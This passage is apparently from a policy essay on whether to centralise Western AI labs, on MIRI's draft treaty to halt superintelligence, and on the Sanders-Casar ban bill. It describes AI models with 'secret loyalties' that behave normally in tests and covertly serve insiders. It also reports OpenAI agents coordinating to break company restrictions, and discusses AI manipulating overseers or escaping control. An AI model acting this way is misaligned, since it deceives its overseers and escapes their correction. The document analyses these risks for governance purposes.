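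Guarding against such conversations means vetting and monitoring people. According to one senior researcher, well over half of the researchers at leading laboratories came from abroad, and many were Chinese nationals. The Chinese government can pressure their relatives at home. A project would have to either exclude them and lose some of its best people, or keep them and watch them closely.

Harris and Harris also visited a data centre with former special forces soldiers. One of the soldiers described an attack that would cost less than $20,000 and destroy a key component. It would put a building that had cost about $2 billion out of use, and the centre's head of security said that repairs would take at least six months. Protection against this attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Other weaknesses would take years to fix, because China makes many of the transformers and other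 parts that data centres need and could hide back doors in them. Teams who had studied the problem had provisionally decided that an existing data centre could not reach the necessary standard.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, since the sources are mostly anonymous and the published copy leaves out the technical details. Even if all of it is true, it is a better argument for tighter security than for a merger. The government could brief several laboratories on threats, test their defences and pay for safer components. Harris and Harris recommended that the government start such measures whether or not there was a national project, and they deliberately avoided the debate about how to organise one.

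Their findings on sabotage are arguably a reason to keep the laboratories separate. Intelligence specialists had told them that a training cluster spread over several states would be too vulnerable, because an enemy could attack the links between the sites. A single project would therefore probably have its main cluster in one region, and one successful attack could stop the whole Western effort for half a year. If there were five laboratories and one was attacked, the other four could carry on.

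Harris and Harris thought the project would use too much electricity to be hidden. They expected China to respond by speeding up its own work and trying to disrupt the project, which Hadshar and Davidson also considered possible. But Harris and Harris thought China would do the same to a private company that came close to superintelligence. If they are right, the technology will become a more attractive target once it is valuable enough, whoever owns it, and a merger would only affect when that happens.

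*America's Superintelligence Project* went further than most calls for better security. Every experienced operator interviewed for the report thought that defence alone would fail, so it called for the project to disrupt Chinese AI work from the start. The report acknowledged that this could lead to escalation. Such disruption would also draw the project into the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues described, which weakens the premise that control is feasible.

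### Who would notice an abuse

Hadshar and Davidson were most worried about concentration of power. Today, if one laboratory misuses its AI, people at the others have the expertise to notice and a commercial reason to say so. A merger would put nearly all of these experts under the same management.

A single project would also narrow access to AI. Competing companies have to sell good models cheaply and soon, or they lose their customers. A monopoly could charge more, sell less and keep its best systems for itself, which would leave everyone outside it weaker. Finally, a single project would have closer ties to the government. The president can give much more attention to one project than to each of five. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would each be less able to resist the other.

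Davidson and Hadshar developed this worry with Lukas Finnveden in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025. Aschenbrenner's Project had already raised the danger of replacing soldiers and officials with machines that openly obey whoever is in charge. Davidson and his colleagues described two less visible ways to stage a coup, which they called secret loyalties and exclusive access.

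An AI has a secret loyalty if it behaves normally in tests but secretly serves a particular person or group when the stakes are high. A few insiders at a laboratory could train one this way. If the laboratory then used it to design the next model, it could pass the loyalty on, and so could each of its successors. Eventually the armed forces and the civil service might depend on systems that would all side with the same person at once. Independent experts with comparable models would have the best chance of finding such a loyalty before then. A merger would leave fewer of these experts, and a single secret loyalty could reach every institution that used Western AI.

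Without tampering with a project's strongest model, its leaders could use exclusive access to plan a coup, find flaws in military computers and design weapons, while everybody who might oppose them had only weaker models. Competition makes this harder, because a company earns nothing from a model it never sells. But competition does not prevent exclusive access, since the competing American laboratories already keep some of their strongest models unreleased.

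*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that the armed forces buy AI from several suppliers. A single project could adopt the first two measures, but a complete merger would rule out the third.

Hadshar and Davidson considered several ways to limit the power of a single project. The government could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. It could also forbid the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. They thought such rules would be less robust than real competition, because a laboratory with rivals has to sell its services to survive, whereas rules last only as long as somebody enforces them. They had seen no convincing account of what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances. Hobbes had raised the same difficulty about limits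 on a sovereign.

*AI centralization and the one ring* argues that a few projects would be considerably less worrying than one, but that they might collude, and that even three would be a great concentration of power. One reader of Hadshar and Davidson's note added that who controls the project matters only if people control the AI. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to escape will therefore care less about who runs the project.

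Hadshar and Davidson concluded that the effect of centralising was very unclear, and that anybody who felt very confident it would be good was making a mistake. Their best guess was that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They said they could be wrong if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulators could not stop a race between companies, if China did not speed up much, if somebody designed robust limits on a monopoly, or if loss of control was a bigger danger than they thought. They put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent.

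They expected how well either arrangement was run to matter more than which one was chosen. Running either well also depends on a competent government. Some readers opposed a merger because they expected the president to appoint somebody reckless to run it. But an administration that would do that would probably also regulate separate laboratories badly, so the objection is a weaker argument for keeping them separate than it seems.

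### Is each project another chance of disaster?

One reader thought that Hadshar and Davidson had missed the best argument for a merger, which the reader based on Bostrom's urn metaphor. Each AGI project draws a ball from the urn, and some of the balls are misaligned AIs. If a single misaligned AI can destroy everyone, the world should draw as few balls as possible.

Suppose that there are five projects, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

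$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 22.6\%.$$

A single project would have a risk of only 5 per cent, but it might also bring an extra risk $a$ that its leaders abuse their power. If that would be just as bad, the single project is safer when

$$0.95(1 - a) > 0.95^5, \quad \text{or} \quad a < 1 - 0.95^4 \approx 18.5\%.$$

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has a reliable estimate of any of them. On these assumptions, a merger would be worthwhile even if it added a 15 per cent risk of dictatorship.

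Independence is the least plausible of these assumptions. The laboratories use similar designs and chips, hire one another's staff and copy one another's methods. If they all rely on the same alignment technique and it fails above a certain level of ability, they will all fail, and a merger would not help. To allow for this, let $c$ be the chance of a shared flaw that makes every project fail, and $s$ the chance that a given project fails for reasons specific to it. Each project still has a total risk of 5 per cent, so $(1 - c)(1 - s) = 0.95$. The single project is now safer only if $a < 1 - (1 - s)^4$.

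| Chance of a shared flaw ($c$) | Total risk from five projects | Extra risk of abuse that cancels the benefit of merging |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.6% | 18.5% |
| 2.5% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| 4% | 8.9% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 0% |

If about half the risk is shared, the margin falls by almost half. If all of it is shared, five projects are no more dangerous than one, and any added risk of abuse makes the merger a mistake.

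The comparison also depends on how China responds to a Western merger. If the merger led China to rush, raising the risk of its project from 5 to 10 per cent, the margin with independent failures would drop from 18.5 to about 14 per cent. If the Chinese risk stayed at 5 per cent, the comparison would not change, because the same danger would be added in both cases.

Other changes favour merging. Many people would consider a dictatorship less bad than extinction. If it were half as bad, the acceptable risk of abuse would double to about 37 per cent. A single project might also be safer than each of the five because it would not have to race the other four. Hadshar and Davidson's low estimate of the danger from misaligned AI weakens the case for merging. If the total risk from several projects is under 10 per cent, a merger cannot remove more than that, so the acceptable risk of equally bad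 abuse must also be under 10 per cent.

Counting projects is also a flawed way to measure the danger, which comes from training and using new AI systems. One large project could train as many of them as five small ones, so a merger reduces the risk only if the merged project trains fewer systems or checks each more carefully before continuing. The argument also assumes that one bad AI is enough for a catastrophe. If other laboratories' well-behaved systems could detect and contain it, extra projects would provide some protection as well as some risk.

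### Rules for a single project

The size of $a$ depends on who could stop the project's leaders. Harris and Harris thought the checks and balances of American democracy would "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence". An official appointed for four years could gain more power than any ruler in history. Some of the people they interviewed feared the same of the current heads of AI companies, so keeping the laboratories private does not avoid the danger.

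Harris and Harris started from the chain of command for nuclear weapons. The designers of a project would have to decide how many people must approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, and how to find out whether someone in the chain is under foreign pressure. This is harder with AI because an officer in charge of a nuclear missile has few choices beyond whether to fire and where to aim, while the operator of an AI can ask it for anything. Somebody would therefore have to check the instructions as well as the person giving them. Harris and Harris suggested that nobody should be allowed to consult a highly persuasive AI alone, and that overseers should speak directly to researchers rather than rely on what the researchers' managers pass on.

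Harris and Harris wanted the government to supervise the project, probably through the Department of Energy, while AI companies did the daily work. Officials doubted that the government could run the project. The government would also have struggled to pay for it. The largest technology companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal spending that Congress decides each year. Harris and Harris proposed that private investors keep paying for more capable AI in return for a share of the profits, and that the government pay for security, control and oversight. This is probably realistic, but investors who expect a return will have a reason to oppose a pause.

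Harris and Harris acknowledged that checks take time and that secrecy requires a small group. They argued that people who fear concentrated power should still want the United States to be far ahead, because a Chinese superintelligence would belong to Xi Jinping. That is a reason to prefer an American project to a Chinese one, but it does not bear on whether there should be one American project or several.

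More specific rules appeared in September 2025, when Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, described seven features that would make a project run by the American government less dangerous. She took no position on whether to centralise, but noted that such a project might not need to nationalise any companies. The president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to direct so many chips to the project that nobody else could train a leading model, though lawyers dispute how far that power goes.

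In her design, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. One designated person would carry out the order, with no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which the American government set up in 1959 for intelligence about immediate threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

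Congress would give a board of civilian experts the power to forbid the project from training a large model, using it internally or giving it new permissions. Before each of these steps, the project's engineers would have to show the board that it was safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. American regulators require something similar of nuclear reactor designers, who must show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse admitted that nobody yet knew how to make such a case for AI much more advanced than that of 2025, and concluded that a project following her rules would probably have to pause.

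Several other features are meant to stop the project from deceiving itself. The people who estimate the risk would be separate from those who manage it. Those who assess China's progress would be separate from those who build the AI, because the builders might exaggerate the Chinese threat to justify going faster. Some Manhattan Project scientists later thought false beliefs about German progress had made them less cautious. The project would also limit how much AI systems could speed up its research. If AI systems made the research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to check each month's work.

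Hastings-Woodhouse saw one clear advantage in a single project, which was that it could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American competitor would overtake it. Anthropic's safety policy had an exception for that case, of the kind Miotti had criticised. But a regulator could impose the same threshold on every American laboratory, and most of the other features she described would also work in separate companies.

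The proposal is weakest on concentrated power, the risk that most worried Hadshar and Davidson. Hastings-Woodhouse set this risk aside as beyond her scope, though she said it deserved serious attention. Her design lets the president order a halt at any time, but it has no equally strong protection against a president who ignores the board and orders the work to continue. She mentioned emergency shutdowns or military intervention as possible responses to a coup by the project's staff, but neither would help much if the president, as commander-in-chief, was leading the coup, or if the army already relied on the project's AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues for one alternative, a project that several governments jointly control.

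### A monopoly on pre-training alone

Hadshar and Davidson suggested a compromise that would centralise only part of AI development. Developers first "pre-train" a model on vast amounts of data, which takes a lot of computing power. They then train it further to follow instructions and do particular jobs, and build products around it. Under the compromise, one project would do all the largest pre-training runs and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them.

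Western companies would then have no reason to race each other to larger pre-training runs. The law would limit the project to pre-training, safety testing and the work these require, so it could not charge the public monopoly prices or use its AI for lobbying. The public would still get the benefits of competition.

But the exceptions may be large enough to defeat the purpose. The project could still use its models internally as AI researchers, so it would have the strongest AI first and could start an intelligence explosion without selling anything. Companies could also keep racing to improve the models after pre-training. By early 2025, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had shown that further training, and more computing power for each answer, could greatly improve a model's reasoning. A monopoly on pre-training controls neither. Each company that receives a copy of the weights also gives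 thieves another place to steal them from, which weakens the security case for centralising.

The laboratories could also stay separate under a rule that keeps any of them from getting too far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson proposed that the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grew at the rate Aschenbrenner estimated for 2019 to 2023, this would keep the rivals within about ten months of the leader. The proposal was partly a reply to people who think a merger is inevitable because one laboratory will eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage.

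Others expect a merger because training will become too expensive for more than one company. Hadshar and Davidson answered that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both still profit. Rising costs could therefore reduce the number of laboratories but still leave more than one. A government that wants control for national security can also use contracts and regulation.

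## A worldwide halt backed by force, 2025–2026

The debate about merging the Western laboratories was about how many projects should build AGI. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, wants no project in any country to build superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely. Stopping every developer on Earth would require a powerful enforcer, which would be under the same ban as everyone else. The plan would therefore concentrate the power to police AI but not the technology itself, whereas MAGIC would have banned others from training while running its own laboratory.

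This makes capture less dangerous than it would be under a monopoly. Somebody who took over the enforcer would gain inspectors and intelligence files, which are still dangerous, but not a decisive strategic advantage. But the enforcer has to restrain the whole world, including the countries that run it, until somebody solves alignment, which MIRI thinks could take decades.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

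Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), a book for general readers. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding of AI would cause human extinction.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a careful developer is as deadly as a careless one, so choosing the right laboratory would not help. A ban in one country would not be enough either, because AI developed abroad could kill the same people. They therefore wanted the major powers to gather the most powerful AI chips in places that inspectors from several countries could monitor. They suggested making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 anywhere else. They also wanted to ban the publication of research into more efficient AI methods, and wanted governments to be ready to destroy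 a secret data centre if its owners would not close it.

The ban on research fills a gap in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky's 2023 essay for Time, which relied on lowering the compute cap as algorithms improved.

Many readers will find the thesis too confident. For them, MIRI argues that even the chance of extinction from AI that many experts give, around 10 per cent, is far more than governments tolerate from nuclear power stations. That justifies doing a great deal about the risk, but a lower estimate also makes the dangers of enforcement matter more, as with the air strikes in the Time essay.

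### The limits in the draft agreement

MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty in November 2025, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The draft shares only the structure of Hobbes's argument.

Article I of MIRI's draft would require more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear states that sign promise not to help others get the bomb. Each member would promise not to build a superintelligence, to prevent anyone in its territory from building one, and to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop non-members. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four built bombs. The world has survived those exceptions, but MIRI does not expect it to survive one superintelligence.

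Article II defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has this ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than $10^{22}$ FLOP | Free |
| Training with $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
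| Training with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

MIRI would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so the draft limits training compute instead. The upper limit is the same as in the 2023 MAGIC proposal. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. People had already downloaded many of these models, so the draft also limits how much further anyone may train them.

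To do a run in the middle band, a developer would have to hand over its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. It would then need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom could refuse.

The limit on clusters follows from the limits on training. At low precision, and half of its top speed, an H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so 16 of them reach the lower limit in

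$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 625{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about a week. Reaching the upper limit would take them two years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

Article V gives members 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. Big data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, with inspectors inside. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. MIRI thinks that intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For small sites, governments would have to rely on sales records, reporting laws and informants.

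That uncertainty matters because a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need only weeks to reach the upper limit. MIRI replies that it set the limit well below the level it considers dangerous, so one breach would not be a catastrophe. That margin shrinks as algorithms improve.

### Chips, research and researchers

Articles VI and VII cover AI chips from the factory to the data centre. MIRI is fairly optimistic about controlling them because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes a machine essential to producing them, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Members could easily buy chips from one another, but not chipmaking equipment, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Non-members normally couldn't buy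 either.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing. They could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of declared work to see whether the results match. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between chips could prevent people from training new models while still letting them use existing ones. If inspectors could not verify a site, its owner would have to turn the chips off. MIRI estimated that chips secure enough for remote monitoring were two to five years away.

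Limits on hardware would not last long without limits on research. On average, developers have needed about a third as much computation each year to reach the same capability. If that continued, the time $t$ before a run at the lower limit produced what a run at the upper limit produces today would satisfy

$$3^t = 100, \quad \text{so} \quad t \approx 4.2 \text{ years}.$$

Anyone with 16 unmonitored chips could then do in a week what the treaty was supposed to prevent. A single discovery could also make this possible sooner. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

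Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general AI, training spread over many sites, and the design and manufacture of AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish work in the prohibited category. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about atomic weapons secret from the moment somebody has it, even if that person never worked for the government. It is an awkward precedent because the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

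American and Chinese officials would enforce the research limits by interviewing former AI researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in organisations that might resume the forbidden research. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. It notes that an international centre founded in 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, and suggests that governments could do the same for AI researchers.

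Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This may be the best protection against a secret project, since some of the people working on one would presumably be afraid of it.

### Two enforcers, each with a veto

An Executive Council would run the agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China. Each could veto any decision. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

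MIRI presents this arrangement as a reflection of who has power over AI, and neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept less. But it makes the agreement weakest against those two countries, where enforcement matters most. A member that suspects a secret site can request an inspection, and if the council approves it by consensus, the country concerned must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The draft makes no exception to the consensus rule for sites in a council member's own territory, so China and the United States could each block inspections at home. Either could also block a finding that someone has broken the rules.

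The draft partly makes up for this by having each country run its own intelligence operations and giving both countries everything the technical body learns. Each would probably detect a large violation by the other, and could then ask for an explanation, threaten sanctions or invoke Article XII.

Article XII covers what MIRI calls "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is building a superintelligence may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. Except in emergencies, it must first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly state its target and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

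A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It remains a legitimate target if it goes on to build dangerous AI. MIRI mentions a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

This coalition would be something like Hobbes's sovereign to every other country, but only a league between its two leaders, like the alliance in the Time essay. The two would have to deter each other, much as in the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues described, but they would also have inspectors and agreed limits, which should prevent some attacks based on mistakes. Hobbes held that a party could abandon a covenant only if it had a new reason for suspicion, and good inspections would show each side whether it had one.

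### The case for predictable force

Yudkowsky defended this use of force in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 13 April 2026. He started from the libertarian observation that all law rests on violence, since someone who refuses to pay a tax, then to pay a fine, and then to stay in jail will eventually face a gun. He accepted this but thought it mattered a great deal whether people can predict and avoid the violence.

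He thought a state monopoly on violence was valuable because it limits force to a few sources, such as the country, the state and the city, whose rules people can learn. A police officer's bullet does as much damage as anyone else's, but people who know the rules can usually avoid it, even when the rules are unjust. He wanted a ban on superintelligence to work the same way, and argued that forbidding people to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips into an illegal data centre adds very little to the restrictions most people already live under.

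The post appeared after somebody had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Some opponents of AI regulation had argued that people who expect extinction must logically favour such attacks. Yudkowsky replied that the attacks would be useless as well as wrong. If Altman disappeared, another executive would take over, and if a company closed, others would buy its chips. He argued that stopping 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everybody's death rather than save 5 per cent of humanity, and that the only workable rule was a worldwide one, which only states could enforce.

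Yudkowsky's argument differs from Hobbes's but reaches a similar conclusion. Hobbes wanted a power strong enough that nobody would dare to break a promise. Yudkowsky put more weight on how predictably force would be used, and a state can fail to meet that standard. One reader objected that governments often make exceptions for themselves, and that the English Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules the Crown was breaking.

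MIRI's draft partly meets Yudkowsky's standard, because a developer can count operations and chips and so know in advance whether it is breaking the rules. It falls short because Article XII lets any member attack when it believes it has credible evidence, with a review only afterwards. If the treaty had a hundred members, each could decide on its own to attack, though in practice only a few could strike a distant data centre. A treaty that required both council members to approve an attack on a third country beforehand would be closer to what he described.

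His hardest example was North Korea, which he believed had about 50 nuclear weapons. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he wanted the United States and China to threaten to destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He did not expect North Korea to respond with a nuclear attack, because it would not survive the consequences. Such restraint seems likely but is far from certain. The example also assumes that the United States and China agree, which is the most difficult part to achieve.

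### A ban in one country

The United States government already has a monopoly on force at home, so an American ban does not need a new sovereign. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. That July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders's office cited the incident in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

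The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that an AI would count as superintelligent if it outperformed people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with $10^{25}$ operations or more, a threshold ten times MIRI's upper limit. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

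A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, compares the prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons and says a company could face the "corporate death penalty".

The most detailed criticism came in November from the libertarian magazine Reason. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) pointed out that the bill also outlaws any system with one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors had said that existing models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own description the bill would make it a crime to develop, possess, fund or deploy the leading models of 2026.

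Supporters could defend the temporary pause by saying that they want to stop the leading laboratories, so the bill should cover those laboratories' models. That defense fails for the permanent ban, because if today's best models already have a forbidden trait, the new department would have few advanced systems left to license. Reason also objected that the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company can count the operations in a training run before it starts, so a careful one can obey MIRI's numerical limits, although they are cruder than a rule about traits. But it may not know in advance which abilities the model will have. A rule about traits therefore makes it harder to predict when force will be used, and the risk of prison for recklessness makes that worse.

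A narrower bill may win more support. In November, Casar said that he would make stopping "recursive self-improvement", in which AI designs better AI, a priority in the next Congress, and that some Republicans might support him. The current bill uses the term once, without defining it.

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, opposed a permanent and unilateral ban but was open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years. MIRI agrees that acting alone would achieve little. It estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and by December 2026 the gap on benchmarks was shorter than that.

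The bill instructs the government to seek agreements that would ban superintelligence worldwide. Some of the people it would restrain have said they might accept that. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, recorded that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and that Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. If they meant it, they are in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described, and they lack assurance that the others would also hold back.

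### Is there an equivalent of enriched uranium?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that any authority could keep control of advanced AI for long. In May 2026 they published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They noted that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and some military action. That effort was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to avoid. They saw no such bottleneck for AI, because the techniques are well known and a determined country can match the best models within months.

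They expected governments to respond to this erosion by demanding more power. Officials would begin with export controls, then restrict models that anyone can download, then license each new release, and perhaps limit where researchers may travel. A cheaper way to train models could still defeat the system. Each new digital technology might also require another set of restrictions, whereas the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years.

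MIRI would reply that AI does have a physical bottleneck: chips. Their supply chain is narrower than uranium's, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Kapoor and Narayanan were also describing a world where everybody is racing. Competitors match the best models within months partly because they train their own and partly because companies publish their weights or sell access to their systems. If nobody trained a better model, competitors would have nothing new to copy.

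This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Physics fixes roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, while the number of chips needed for an AI of a given capability keeps falling. Restricting chips is useful only while the research ban holds, and ideas are much harder to control than factories. China is also building its own chip industry. A treaty signed soon could plausibly delay superintelligence by years, but there is much less evidence that it could do so by decades.

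Kapoor and Narayanan preferred resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks. After computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and released fixes faster, while nobody restricted access to the internet. For biological weapons, suppliers could screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI, and governments should probably adopt them anyway.

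But the essay is about people who misuse AI, and its remedies work best against harms that society can survive and learn from. They would do little against a superintelligence that could destroy humanity. MIRI adds that even if defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may have it until hospitals and power companies have fixed their systems. Much of the disagreement is about how soon superintelligence could arrive and whether it can be controlled. Somebody who thinks it is far off, or controllable, has little reason to accept the burdens of a halt.

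### How much watching would it take?

A halt also requires governments to watch scientists who have done nothing wrong. Monitoring could extend well beyond the 5,000 technical staff MIRI counts. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the main hardware companies employ around a million, and millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft lets the technical body change which research is forbidden, subject to the council's veto, so the number of people under observation could grow without a new treaty. In a footnote, MIRI suggests that members might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

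Kapoor and Narayanan gave two American examples of how such powers can shrink or expand. In the 1990s the government restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But Americans accepted a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

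Yudkowsky answered the charge of tyranny by pointing to the history of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. Governments slowed its spread considerably without making ordinary people take daily orders from the International Atomic Energy Agency. MIRI accepts that a government could abuse the inspections, but argues that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence it can control, between one and ten people might end up with unmatched power.

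On the lesser evil premise, this comparison favours the halt over the monopolies in earlier proposals, at least while the research ban works. If the ban failed and ordinary computers became powerful enough to train dangerous models, inspectors would have to monitor those computers too or give up. MIRI is unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and says trying would be morally undesirable. Surveillance would therefore be modest if the treaty succeeded early, but could become severe if the treaty was slowly failing, when governments would also be most frightened.

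Delay has already made a halt harder to enforce. MIRI's draft treaty mainly restricts training, on the grounds that the AI of August 2025 did not obviously speed up AI research very much. If AI did speed up research substantially, inspectors would also have to check how people use finished models, which is more intrusive and difficult. In November 2026, according to Reason, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A treaty written now would therefore need rules for using AI as well as training it, and MIRI's draft has few rules on use.

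### Could enforcement start a war?

The precedents MIRI cites for Protective Actions include the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet worm, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They show that governments will use force to stop a dangerous programme. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and sanctions have not made North Korea give up the ones it has.

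An attack on a small country might well stay limited if the United States and China both supported it. A breakdown between those two would be the dangerous case. MIRI's plan lets members keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and MIRI admits that this would leave less warning if someone broke the agreement. At the speed used earlier, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in less than three hours. A single run of that size would not produce a superintelligence, but the site could keep running for months while the other side decided whether to attack it. If China feared that the United States was about to withdraw, it would have a reason to strike during the notice period, and the United States would have a reason to act first.

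Destroying the chips would make a breakout much slower. MIRI says a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would leave time for diplomacy. But more than a billion people would lose AI services they use, and governments would find that even harder to accept. The mutual shutdown switches look like a better compromise, if engineers can make them secure, because a country could stop a violation without bombing anything. Each government would still have to trust its rival never to use the switch in an unrelated crisis.

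Defenders of the halt can fairly say that a race to superintelligence also risks war, since a country about to lose might attack. Under an agreement, each side would at least know what the other was doing. But the agreement would be safer than a race only if inspections reassured the two governments more than the threat of force alarmed them, and the draft's veto over inspections makes that less likely.

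### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

MIRI conceded in 2025 that no government had the political will for its agreement, so it also described how such an agreement might develop in stages. The first stage would be a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders and other steps to build confidence. MIRI listed hotlines for AI emergencies among the measures governments could take immediately.

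Something like this began in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

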